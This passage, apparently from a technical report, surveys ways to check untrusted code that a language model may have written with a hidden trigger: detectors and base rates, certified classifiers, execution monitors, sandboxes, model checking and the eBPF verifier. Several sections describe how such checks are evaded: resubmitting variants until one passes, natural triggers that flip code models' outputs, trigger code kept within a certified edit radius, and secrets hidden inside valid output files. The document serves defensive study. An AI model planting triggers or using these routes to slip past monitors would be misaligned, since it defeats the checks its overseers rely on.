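A detector examines a program and estimates whether it is malicious, usually by comparing it with programs that people have already labelled. Since it can read the code, it may detect a suspicious comparison there without having to guess what triggers the malicious behaviour. Its *detection rate* is the share of malicious programs it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless programs it flags.

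Much of the recent evidence comes from package registries, the public collections from which programmers download ready-made code. Attackers target them because one package can reach many users. In September 2025, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-stealing code into 18 JavaScript packages that together had more than two billion weekly downloads, according to *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026). That study tested 13 language models separately on recognising malicious packages and on recognising particular indicators of malice within them. It also examined how the results varied with model size, prompt and code complexity.

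*MalGuard* (2025) tested whether simpler machine-learning models could detect malicious packages as well as language models. It trained five of them on features extracted from Python packages, and the best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Simple models are fast enough to check new packages as they arrive.

The most informative figures come from a trial on live data. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that ran for 37 days on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python, with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day, or about 92 malicious packages and 74 false alarms over the whole trial, so slightly more than half of the alarms were genuine. In a second trial, at a large software company, the detector had a looser target of 10%, but it monitored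 only 1,596 packages and raised 1.24 false alarms a day. In both trials, there were few enough alarms for a person to check them all.

A live trial like this cannot measure the detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the detector missed. Researchers can measure the rate on a labelled collection, but the malware in it has already been caught by somebody, so the measured rate does not reflect attack methods that nobody has noticed. Registry malware also differs from a model-written program with a carefully hidden trigger, so even an excellent detection rate on PyPI would be weak evidence about the compressor.

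### Base rates

Even if the error rates are accurate, the meaning of an alarm depends on how common malicious programs are. Take a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that one program in 10,000 is malicious. Among a million programs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

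Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are genuine, which is about 0.9%. In general, for a detection rate d, a false positive rate f and a share b of malicious programs,

P(malicious, given an alarm) = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alarms to be genuine. The PyPI trial did much better because its false positive rate was about a tenth of the example's and about one package in a thousand turned out to be malicious.

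If 99% of alarms are false, how much that matters depends on what the customer does with them. If a security engineer has to spend an hour on each alarm, 10,000 alarms will take about five years of work. But if a language model wrote the programs, the customer can throw away every flagged program and ask for another. Losing 1% of the harmless programs may matter little in that case, so a detector with a high false positive rate can be more useful for model-written code than for a registry.

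The ten malicious programs that passed are a bigger worry. A program that passes has about one chance in 99,000 of being malicious, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. This improvement assumes that the attacker submits only one program. An attacker who can run the detector will keep changing the program until it passes. If each version independently had a 10% chance of passing, the attacker would need ten attempts on average, and a language model can write ten versions for very little money.

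An attacker may not even need to change what a program does to fool a detector. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for short pieces of text that flip a code model's output when added to a program. It tested six models, including CodeBERT and GPT-3.5, on tasks that included finding defects. Nobody had tampered with the models' training, but these "natural triggers" were common across the 44 combinations of model, task and target output examined. Many are ordinary variable or function names that happened to appear mostly with one label in the training data. Natural triggers could also work on other models trained on the same data, so an attacker might find one using his own model and use it against somebody else's detector. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may be harder to fool with such triggers, but their error rates on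 ordinary programs would not show whether they are.

### Classifiers with a robustness certificate

Some malware classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to file x. A *robustness certificate* of radius r for x guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every file x′ within distance r of x.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two files as the smallest number of single-byte deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one into the other. It builds a classifier around MalConv, a neural network that labels a program from its raw bytes. The classifier makes many copies of the file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p_del, runs MalConv on what remains of each copy, and takes a vote.

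Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is just what it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore change the expected share of votes for a label by at most 1 − p_del^r. If the label has a share μ and needs a share ν to win, it is safe as long as

μ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ ν, or equivalently r ≤ log(1 + ν − μ) / log p_del.

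Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes. For example, with p_del = 0.995, μ = 0.99 and a simple majority needed to win, the certificate covers any 134 edits. MalConv then receives only one byte in 200 on average, which they report reduces accuracy only slightly.

The certificate is probabilistic because the classifier estimates μ from a sample of copies. If the estimate is too uncertain, the classifier abstains. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and has unlimited computing power. Computing the certificate takes about a thousand runs of the network, while checking every possible set of edits of this size directly would take more than 10^308.

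The main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes, which means that for 91% of the test files, the label was correct and the certificate covered at least 128 edits. The theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same. The correctness of the label is measured on a labelled collection, with the usual limits of such measurements. If the classifier labels a malicious program harmless, a certificate guarantees that it will also label every variant within the certified radius harmless.

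The guarantee can work against the customer when an attacker adds a hidden trigger, because it also covers small edits that make a harmless program malicious. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a compressor harmless, with a certificate of 128 bytes. The code to compare eight bytes with a constant and call a file-writing routine already in the compressor could fit in well under 128 bytes. If an attacker adds that code within the limit, the theorem guarantees that the altered compressor is also labelled harmless.

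Huang and colleagues considered a different attacker, who starts with malware that the classifier already recognises and adjusts it until it passes. Their method lets the customer set different thresholds for the two labels, giving more protection to the label "malicious" and less to "harmless". This suits known malware, where each round of adjustment tends to add to the edit distance. But an attacker with a language model can have it rewrite the whole program from scratch, and the new version may differ from every known sample by many thousands of bytes.

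## What watching or confining a running program can enforce

A customer who cannot find out whether the compressor has a hidden trigger can still prevent it from writing a second file. A program on an ordinary computer has to go through the operating system to open a file, and the operating system can refuse every name except the output file's. This works whether the author stored the trigger as a plain constant, hashed it or obfuscated it, because the refusal depends only on the requested file name.

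An *execution monitor* watches the steps of a running program and intervenes before a forbidden one. It avoids the difficulty behind Rice's theorem because it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. But its decisions can depend only on the steps taken so far in the current run, which limits the properties it can enforce.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave precise definitions of two kinds of property. A *safety* property requires that some bad thing never happens. If t[..i] stands for the first i steps of a trace t, then P is a safety property when

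for every trace t outside P, there is an i such that no trace beginning with t[..i] is in P.

A violation therefore happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. OneOutput is a safety property whose bad thing is a write to a second file. Once the compressor makes that write, the trace violates OneOutput, even if the compressor deletes the file a moment later.

A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, a property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps is the beginning of some trace in P. "The compressor eventually finishes" is a liveness property, because however long the compressor has been running, it might still finish.

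Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The compressor finishes and leaves a correct file" combines a safety property (it never finishes with an incorrect file) with a liveness property (it finishes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every trace except those in S but not in P. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. If L were not a liveness property, some finite beginning would have all its continuations in S but outside P. Removing those continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which is impossible because S is the smallest.

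### Monitors that can only stop the program

Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps so far and can only stop the program. To see why, suppose a monitor enforces P by letting every acceptable trace continue and cutting off all the others. It must cut off any unacceptable trace t after some finite number of steps, when it has seen only t[..i], including the step the program is about to take. Any other trace that begins with t[..i] looks the same to the monitor at that point, so the monitor cuts it off too. Since the monitor never cuts off an acceptable trace, no acceptable trace begins with t[..i], so P is a safety property.

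Such a monitor can't enforce the requirement that the compressor eventually finishes. The customer could set a time limit instead, which turns the requirement into a safety property, but Schneider points out that even some safety properties are unenforceable. If the rule is that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, stopping the compressor can't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) adds the case of a program that must perform some action, such as writing a log entry, before it ends. Stopping that program before it writes the entry would itself violate the rule.

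Schneider describes monitors as state machines. One of his examples enforces a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The machine starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the machine moves to a second state that has no transition for sending, so the monitor stops the program if it then tries to send a message.

Deciding what counts as sending is the hard part. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor's definition must include them all. Similarly, the compressor might get its second file by renaming an existing one or by asking another program to write it. A monitor that checks only direct writes enforces a weaker rule than the customer intended. The monitor also needs protection from the program, which could otherwise change the monitor's record of what has happened.

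### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor that can alter a program's actions can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can withhold a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, and perform them only after establishing that the whole series is acceptable.

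Suppose the customer wants the output file to be either absent or a correct compression of the input. This is not a safety property, because a half-written file violates it but writing the remaining bytes fixes the violation. An edit automaton can hold the compressor's writes in memory until the file is complete, decompress it, and release it only if the result matches the input. Every file that reaches the disk then decompresses to the input, even without a proof that the compressor is correct. The monitoring adds work to every run, and the customer gets no file when the compressor makes a mistake. The customer must also trust the monitor's decompressor.

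The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal* properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely release what it has held back. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every such property, provided that a program can decide whether a finite trace satisfies it and that doing nothing satisfies it. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

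It does not include the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could close every file but always open the next one before closing the previous one. After the first step, some file would always be open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could safely release the actions.

A monitor also can't hold back some actions while it decides whether to allow them. As Ligatti and colleagues note, it can't pretend to send an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to actually send the email.

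### Secrets and pairs of runs

Noninterference, the requirement that secrets do not affect public output, is a hyperproperty, so a single trace may not reveal a violation. Suppose the compressor reads a licence key, which is secret, and writes a file that the customer will publish. The first byte of the file has no assigned use. For a given input file, consider two traces:

- Trace A: the key's first bit is 0, and the compressor writes 0 in the spare byte.
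- Trace B: the key's first bit is 1, and the compressor writes 1 in the spare byte.

A compressor that always writes 0 to the spare byte can produce trace A, and one that always writes 1 can produce trace B. Neither reveals anything about the key. A leaking compressor, which copies the key's first bit into the spare byte, produces trace A or trace B depending on the key. Any property of individual traces that both harmless compressors satisfy must hold for A and B, so the leaking compressor satisfies it too. A monitor that watches one run therefore cannot distinguish the leaking compressor from the harmless ones.

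The requirement needs a condition on pairs of traces. One version, which Clarkson and Schneider call observational determinism, is roughly

for all traces t and t′ of the program, if the public inputs of t and t′ agree, then their public outputs agree.

Traces A and B together violate this condition.

A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule on single traces. For example, it could forbid the compressor from writing to the public file after reading the key. The monitor would stop the leaking compressor, but it would also stop a harmless one that reads the key to check its licence before starting work.

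The alternative is to analyse the program before it runs, using a construction called *self-composition*. Make a copy P′ of the program P, with every variable renamed so that the two cannot affect each other, and join them into one program:

1. Start with the same public input file for P and P′, but allow any two keys.
2. Run P, then run P′.
3. Check that the two output files are the same.

Each trace of the combined program contains one run of P and one of P′. The bad pair A and B becomes one bad trace, in which step 3 fails, so a tool that checks ordinary safety properties can look for it. Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version of this result, with the copies running in parallel. If at most k traces are enough to demonstrate each violation of a requirement, then checking the requirement for P is equivalent to checking a safety property for k copies of P.

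Rice's theorem still applies to the combined program, so a sound tool will sometimes have to return "don't know". The sequential version above also misses one kind of leak, because it compares the outputs only after both runs have finished. A compressor that ran forever whenever the key's first bit was 1 would pass the check. The method can't check some hyperproperties at all, such as a limit on the average response time over all runs. No finite set of slow runs can prove that the limit is broken, because enough fast runs could still bring the average down.

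### Analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared three ways to enforce a policy on an arbitrary program, including static analysis and monitoring. A static analysis must always finish, and must accept or reject the program before it runs, so it can enforce exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide. An algorithm can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps, but not whether it obeys OneOutput, which forbids certain writes. A monitor can enforce OneOutput by stopping the program just before a forbidden write. A static analysis that rejected every program that violates OneOutput would also reject some that obey it.

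This comparison leaves out some practical advantages of an analysis. It adds nothing to the running time, whereas a monitor usually slows the program down. It also finds a problem before the program has done any work, while a monitor may intervene halfway through a job that somebody then has to undo.

A rewriter changes the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require a rewriter R to meet two conditions for every program p:

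- R(p) satisfies the policy.
- If p already satisfies the policy, then R(p) is equivalent to p.

The definition of equivalence is a separate choice, but two programs usually count as equivalent if they behave the same way in the respects the customer cares about. A rewriter can insert a monitor's checks into the program itself. Schneider describes prototypes that do this for Intel machine code and for Java.

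Rewriting can also enforce some policies that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a directory that contains a secret file. An untrusted program may list the directory, but must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. This is a form of noninterference, which a monitor cannot enforce by watching one run. The rewriter changes the program so that every listing leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file, without changing the behavior of a program that would have ignored it.

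The rewriter works without determining which kind of program it was given, which no algorithm could do in every case. Confinement in general likewise covers every program, even one written by an attacker who has studied the mechanism, but only for the actions the policy lists, and it does not identify malicious programs. If a monitor stops the compressor from opening a second file, the customer learns that this compressor misbehaves, but if the monitor never intervenes, the compressor could still be malicious, because its trigger may not have arrived yet.

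Customers also have to trust the rewriter. Hamlen's doctoral thesis reduces this problem with a certified rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform, which comes with a formal proof that the code it produces satisfies the policy.

### One memory write in a sandbox

A monitor that shares memory with an untrusted program is vulnerable, because the program could overwrite the monitor's data. Operating systems usually separate the two by running them as different processes, but switching between processes slows them down if they communicate often. *Software fault isolation*, which *Gobi* (2019) dates to 1993, keeps them in one process and restricts the untrusted program's machine code so that it can use only its own region of memory, the sandbox.

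Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, study a recent design for ARM processors called Lightweight Fault Isolation, or LFI. Each program gets a sandbox of 4 GiB. Suppose the compressor's C source contains the line

`buffer[i] = b;`

The compiler works out the address of `buffer[i]` and puts it in one of the processor's registers, say x5. It then produces an instruction that stores the byte at that address:

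`strb w0, [x5]`

Nothing in this instruction guarantees that x5 points into the sandbox. If i is too large, or the author is malicious, the address could belong to the monitor. LFI's tools therefore replace the instruction with two others:

`add x18, x21, w5, uxtw`
`strb w0, [x18]`

Register x21 always holds the address where the sandbox starts, which is a multiple of 4 GiB. The first instruction takes the lower 32 bits of x5, adds them to x21 and puts the result in x18. Say the sandbox starts at address 700000000 in hexadecimal and x5 holds 300001234, which lies outside it. The `add` keeps only the last eight digits, 00001234, so x18 becomes 700001234 and the byte lands inside the sandbox. If x5 already points into the sandbox, the `add` leaves the address unchanged.

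The customer doesn't have to trust the compiler or the tools that made this replacement. Before the program runs, a separate checker reads the machine code and accepts only instructions on a fixed list. Roughly, no instruction may change x21, only an `add` of the form above may change x18, and only x18 may supply the address for a read or write. An attacker gains nothing by skipping the first instruction and jumping straight to the second, because x18 always holds a safe address.

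An eight-byte write that starts at the last byte of the sandbox would extend past its end. The stack pointer, which the checker also lets programs use as an address, can move slightly outside the sandbox. In the simpler of LFI's two variants, the 4 GiB on either side of the sandbox are *unmapped*, meaning no memory is attached to those addresses and any attempt to use them ends the program.

### What has been proved about the checker

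Earlier versions of LFI's checker were unsound, because some instructions on the list changed registers in ways that its designers had not expected. Sotoudeh and Yedidia therefore set out to verify the list. They wrote down an *invariant*, a condition that should hold before every step. It requires, among other things, that x21 holds the start of the sandbox and that x18 and the stack pointer are inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of it. For each allowed instruction, they checked that if the invariant holds beforehand, then

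1. the instruction does not successfully read, write or execute anything outside the sandbox, and
2. afterwards, either the program has ended or the invariant still holds.

If the program starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, then by induction every later state satisfies it too, however long the program runs and in whatever order it executes the instructions. The check covers programs of every length, although it is applied to only one instruction at a time.

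An ARM instruction is 32 bits long, so there are 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them to find which ones it accepts. They then translated the effect of each accepted instruction into logic, using a formal description of the processor, and used an automatic solver to search for violations. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two variants. They found some omissions in LFI's written specification and, after clarifying it, found no bugs in the checker.

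The result assumes that the solver and the description of the processor are correct. Sotoudeh and Yedidia also left out race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. The largest gap is that they did not verify the *runtime*, the trusted code that sets up the sandbox and carries out the program's requests. OneOutput depends on the runtime because the compressor has to open files through it, and the proof about memory does not prevent a faulty runtime from opening the wrong file.

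### WebAssembly

WebAssembly, which *WADE* (2026) traces to the web standards body W3C in 2015, applies the same idea to a portable instruction format. It has replaced Native Client, an earlier software fault isolation system, in browsers, and *Gobi* argues that it can also confine ordinary software libraries. A WebAssembly program, called a module, keeps its data in one array of bytes. The compressor's write to `buffer[i]` becomes a write to a numbered position in that array, and the system running the module must ensure the position is within bounds. A module can open files only through functions that its host provides, so WebAssembly can serve as a restricted language in which every program satisfies OneOutput.

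WebAssembly's guarantee depends on the compiler, while LFI's does not, because LFI checks the final machine code. A WebAssembly system usually checks the module before compiling it, so a compiler bug can turn a safe module into unsafe machine code. *TrustMee* (2026) runs untrusted modules in Wasmtime, a widely used system whose compiler is Cranelift. It cites two bugs, from 2021 and 2023, in which Cranelift produced code for Intel-type processors that could have let a module escape. *AndroWasm* (2026) cites another bug in Wasmtime's code generator as evidence that correct rules for the language are not enough. Researchers have since formally verified Cranelift's rules for translating operations into machine instructions, and a separate checker validates how it assigns registers. *TrustMee* treats both as support for trusting Wasmtime, but still counts the risk of escape as part of its trusted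 base.

A program in a perfect sandbox can still damage its own data. According to *WADE*, a module cannot mark any part of its array as read-only, as an ordinary program can, so a bug may overwrite data that was never supposed to change. *Walma* (2026) describes how this can harm the host, which tends to use the values a module returns without checking them. In a browser, a corrupted value can become attacker-controlled markup in the web page, although the module never leaves its sandbox.

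The compressor could do something similar on purpose. When it receives its trigger, it could use the one place it may write to store a malformed file designed to exploit a bug in whichever program opens it next. It could also hide the customer's secrets in a file that decompresses perfectly. In either case it would satisfy OneOutput, so neither the monitor nor the sandbox would intervene.

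## Bounded checks and conservative analysis

A monitor intervenes only once the program is running. A customer who wants an answer before then has to analyse the code, and no analysis can be right about every program. *Bounded model checking* checks every input for a limited number of steps, so it can miss malicious behaviour that occurs later. *Abstract interpretation* covers all steps but approximates the program's values, so it rejects some harmless programs.

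### Unrolling a program for k steps

In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced bounded model checking as a way to find errors in circuits. It works just as well on software. A state s is everything in the program's memory plus its position in the code. Three formulas describe the program and the property:

- I(s): the program can start in state s.
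- T(s, s′): the program can go from s to s′ in one step.
- Bad(s): state s violates the property.

To check the first k steps, the tool makes k + 1 copies of the state, s₀ to sₖ, and joins them into one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

A solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a trace that leads to a violation, and anyone can replay it. If it proves that there are none, no run violates the property within k steps. If it runs out of time, the customer still doesn't know whether any run does.

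The input is part of the state and the formula does not fix its value, so a single check covers all inputs. It would find the compressor's plain eight-byte trigger, provided that it allows files of at least eight bytes. Tools usually start with a small k and increase it, so the first violation they find is also the shortest. Biere and colleagues checked all 16 output bits of a multiplier circuit in about 18 minutes with their better solver, while two versions of the standard tool of the time failed after seven or eight bits.

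The method can also find some violations of liveness properties by looking for a trace that returns to an earlier state and so could repeat forever. In one example from the 1999 paper, a three-bit register should be empty after three shifts, but a design error feeds in ones instead of zeros. The solver finds a state in which the register is full of ones and stays full however often it shifts.

### A second file on call 1,001

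Suppose a server uses the compressor as a library and calls it once for each file. This version ignores the contents of the files. It keeps a count c of the calls so far and writes a second file on call 1,001. If one call is one step, the formula for k = 1,000 is

c₀ = 0 ∧ c₁ = c₀ + 1 ∧ … ∧ c₁₀₀₀ = c₉₉₉ + 1 ∧ (c₀ = 1001 ∨ … ∨ c₁₀₀₀ = 1001).

The first part forces every cᵢ to equal i, so none of them can be 1,001. The solver correctly reports that the formula has no solution. With k = 1,001, the formula has one more copy of the counter, and the solver finds the violation.

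The check with k = 1,000 is much stronger than a test of 1,000 calls because it covers every possible sequence of files, but it doesn't reach the call that matters. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023), which describes an analyser for C programs, says that the limit under-approximates the states a program can reach and can miss violations that take many steps. An attacker can exploit this easily, because changing 1,001 to a million means editing one constant, while the customer's formula grows with every extra step.

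The limit also needs a unit. Biere and colleagues count steps of a circuit, while tools for C programs usually count how many times they unroll each loop. One pass through a loop can contain anywhere from one machine instruction to thousands.

### When a bounded result covers every run

If a loop can never run more than k times, checking k copies of it covers every case. *CBMC* (2023), a paper on a widely used bounded model checker for C, describes how the tool can establish such a limit on iterations with an *unwinding assertion*. After the last copy of the loop, CBMC adds the claim that the loop has finished, and the solver looks for a run in which the claim is false. If there is no such run, the assertion holds and the result no longer depends on the limit. In a binary search example, a limit of six is enough. With any lower limit, the assertion fails and CBMC produces a trace that needs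 another iteration.

Another tool, CPAchecker, reflects this distinction in its results. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a bounded check returns FALSE if it finds a violation, TRUE if it finds none and has fully unrolled every loop, and UNKNOWN otherwise. For the counting compressor with a limit of 1,000, it would correctly return UNKNOWN.

Unwinding assertions take a lot of computation to check for loops that run many times, and they always fail for a loop that never ends. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software* (2014) switches them off because the programs it studies consist of one big endless loop. A server that keeps calling a compressor has the same structure.

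Every program with finitely many states has a *completeness threshold*, a number of steps within which a violation must occur if one can occur at all. Biere and colleagues use the *diameter*, the smallest d such that whenever the program can get from one state to another, it can do so in at most d steps. A compressor that keeps no state between calls has a diameter of one call, so checking a single call shows whether any call can cause a violation. The counting compressor does keep state. If its counter has 32 bits, the diameter is about 4.3 billion calls, and no solver could handle a formula that long.

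Finding the diameter is difficult too. The formula that defines it has the form "for *every* long path there *exists* a shorter one", and Biere and colleagues knew of no efficient way to decide such formulas. They offered a cruder threshold that an ordinary solver can confirm, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This can be far larger than the diameter. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but the longest path without a repeat visits all the states. The threshold worked well for a shifter circuit with ten registers, where the solver confirmed it in about a second and the property in 55 seconds. For a circuit that shares a resource among several users, they had no threshold and reported only that they found no violations of the lengths they tried, 5 and 10.

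*K-induction* often avoids the need for a threshold. It requires the solver to confirm two statements:

1. The first k states of every run are free of violations.
2. Whenever k consecutive states are free of violations, so is the next one.

Together, the two statements imply that no violation ever occurs. The second statement is about any k consecutive states, wherever they start. It is false for the counting compressor with k = 1,000, because the counter can go from 1 to 1,000 without a violation and then reach 1,001. So k-induction does not pass this program, although the ordinary bounded check found no violation.

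A harmless compressor might have a counter that resets to 0 after 1,000 and an old branch that would write a second file if the counter ever equalled 1,005. K-induction with k = 5 proves that this branch never runs. Five harmless values leading up to 1,005 would have to start with 1,000, but the counter goes from 1,000 to 0. Checking five steps therefore covers any number of calls.

With k = 4 the proof fails, because the solver finds the sequence 1,001, 1,002, 1,003, 1,004, 1,005. The real counter never reaches 1,001, but the second statement doesn't exclude states that the program cannot reach. This is the main drawback of k-induction. Nobody knows in advance how large k must be, and if unreachable states form a loop that can lead to a violation, no k is large enough unless the check also rules out repeated states. The usual remedy is to give the solver an extra fact that holds in every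 reachable state. For example, if the solver can assume that c never exceeds 1,000, k = 1 is enough. Abstract interpretation is a good way to find such facts.

### Intervals in place of values

An abstract interpreter runs through the program with descriptions instead of actual values. The simplest useful description is an interval [a, b], which means that the value is somewhere from a to b. Each operation on numbers gets a counterpart on intervals. For addition, as long as the numbers don't overflow, it is

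[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].

Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, give the condition that every such counterpart must meet. Let γ(a) be the set of values that a description a stands for, f the real operation and g its counterpart. Then g is sound if

f(γ(a₁), γ(a₂)) ⊆ γ(g(a₁, a₂)).

In other words, the description of the result must include every value that the real operation could produce. It may include others as well.

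In the compressor whose counter resets, the counter always stays in the interval [0, 1000]. It starts at 0, and each call turns the values 0 to 999 into 1 to 1,000 and turns 1,000 into 0. Since 1,005 lies outside the interval, the compressor passes without any bound on the number of calls. The tool has to find this interval itself. It can start from [0, 0] and enlarge the interval until it stops growing, which takes 1,000 rounds here. Most tools jump to a larger interval early to save time, at the risk of making it too large.

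The counter that never resets gets the interval [0, 2³² − 1], which contains 1,001, so the tool correctly rejects that compressor. The tool also raises a false alarm on a harmless version that adds 2 on each call. That version's counter is always even, so it never equals 1,001, but its interval is practically the same. A tool that also tracked individual bits would record that the last bit is always 0 and accept the program. Tracking more detail removes some false alarms but slows the analysis, and by Rice's theorem no sound analysis that always finishes can remove them all.

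Over-approximation has an advantage against a deliberate attacker, because making a trigger harder to find doesn't make the program any more likely to pass a sound analysis. A solver would have to reverse a hashed trigger, but an interval analysis has no information about the hash, so it treats a match as possible, continues to the code that writes a second file, and rejects the program.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

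Every Linux machine that uses eBPF relies on an analysis of this kind. eBPF lets users load their own programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor performance. A stray memory write in the kernel could corrupt the whole system, so the kernel passes each program to the *verifier* before running it. The verifier accepts a program only if it can show that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. It follows the paths through the program one by one and describes each register's possible values by four intervals (signed and unsigned, at 32 and 64 bits) and a pattern of known and unknown bits.

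*Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026) gives an example. A program reads a length from memory, which could be any value, and is written to copy that many bytes into an eight-byte buffer. Before copying, it exits if the length is more than 8, which leaves the interval [0, 8], and then exits if the length is less than 1, which leaves [1, 8]. Every length in this interval fits in the buffer, so the verifier accepts the copy.

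According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most one million instructions during its analysis, and programs from unprivileged users can contain at most 4,096. An instruction counts toward the million each time the verifier goes through it, and *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) explains that the verifier goes through loops one iteration at a time. A ten-instruction body inside two nested loops of 400 iterations each would therefore count as 1.6 million instructions and exceed the limit, unless the verifier can skip states it has already covered.

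The administrator's programs were once subject to the 4,096 limit too. Starovoitov (2019), one of the kernel's maintainers, removed it for them so that acceptance would depend only on the verifier's "smartness". He described users who set a constant in their program to 100, tried to load the program, and kept lowering the constant until the kernel accepted it. According to the documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it.

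When the verifier reaches this limit of one million, it rejects the program, whereas a bounded model checker that reaches its bound reports that it has found no violation so far. The limit therefore restricts which programs can pass, but the result for a program that passes covers all its runs.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, work through a typical false alarm. A program has an 800-byte buffer. It writes a first record of u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and then a second record directly after it, of at most 800 − u bytes. The second record can't go past byte 800, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But the verifier keeps separate intervals for its starting point and its length:

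- start: [0, 800]
- length: [800, 800] − [0, 800] = [0, 800]
- end: [0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

The intervals no longer show that a late start goes with a short record. The last interval implies that the record could end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. Analyses that track relations between variables would avoid this, but they are slower and would add a lot of code to the kernel.

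Other false alarms come from paths that the program can never take. Suppose the bit pattern shows that a register holds exactly 15, while its interval is still [0, 15]. On the branch where the value is at most 10, the interval shrinks to [0, 10], which contradicts the bits. Older versions of the verifier missed this, combined the two descriptions into the impossible interval [15, 10], and then reset the register to "any value". They then analysed code that could never run, and sometimes rejected the program as a result. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine rebooted, and an entire cluster lost its connections. The researchers have developed a fast test for such contradictions, and the Linux kernel has adopted its core operation.

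Programmers find these rejections hard to deal with. The compiler can cause one by rearranging code without changing what it does. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds that unclear error messages make rejected programs difficult to repair.

### Unsafe programs that it has accepted

A pass is conclusive only if the verifier itself is sound, and it hasn't always been. Yu describes an early error in how it tracked ranges. The same 64 bits can stand for −8 as a signed number and for an enormous unsigned one, and a version from 2016 kept a single range with a signed lower end and an unsigned upper end. By mixing the two kinds of comparison, a program could get the range [0, 1] recorded for a register that actually held −8, and then write outside its buffer. A 2017 version keeps separate ranges and rejects the same program.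 (The kernel documentation guarantees that later kernels will accept whatever earlier ones accepted. Nobody can fix a soundness bug and keep that promise to the letter.)

Bugs have continued to appear. The developer Daniel Xu counted at least 73 bug fixes between kernels 6.3 and 6.13 among changes that touched only the verifier's main file, according to LWN, a Linux news site. Not all of these fixed soundness bugs. In September 2026, Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) listed a batch of fixes for several independent flaws that had let unsafe programs pass the verifier.

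Researchers have used a tool called Agni to prove that the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations satisfy the soundness condition above, in kernel versions up to 7.1-rc1. This removes an important source of errors, but the verifier does much more than arithmetic on ranges. Several of the flaws fixed in September concerned how it tracks pointers that may be null.

### Proofs from outside the kernel

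A more precise analysis inside the kernel would be slower and would have more room for bugs. Sun (2025) proposed a way around this to the kernel developers, the eBPF Certificate Framework, or BCF. When a check fails, the verifier writes down the condition under which the failure could really happen. For the two records in the buffer, it is essentially

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 ∧ u + (800 − u) > 800.

The kernel pauses the analysis and hands this condition to a solver outside the kernel. The solver proves that no u satisfies it, and the kernel checks the proof and resumes the analysis. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. The solver can be very large because the kernel checks its proof instead of relying on the solver to be correct. Sun compares solvers of more than 500,000 lines with a proof checker of about 5,000. This is a limited form of *proof-carrying code*, in which a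 program comes with evidence of its own safety.

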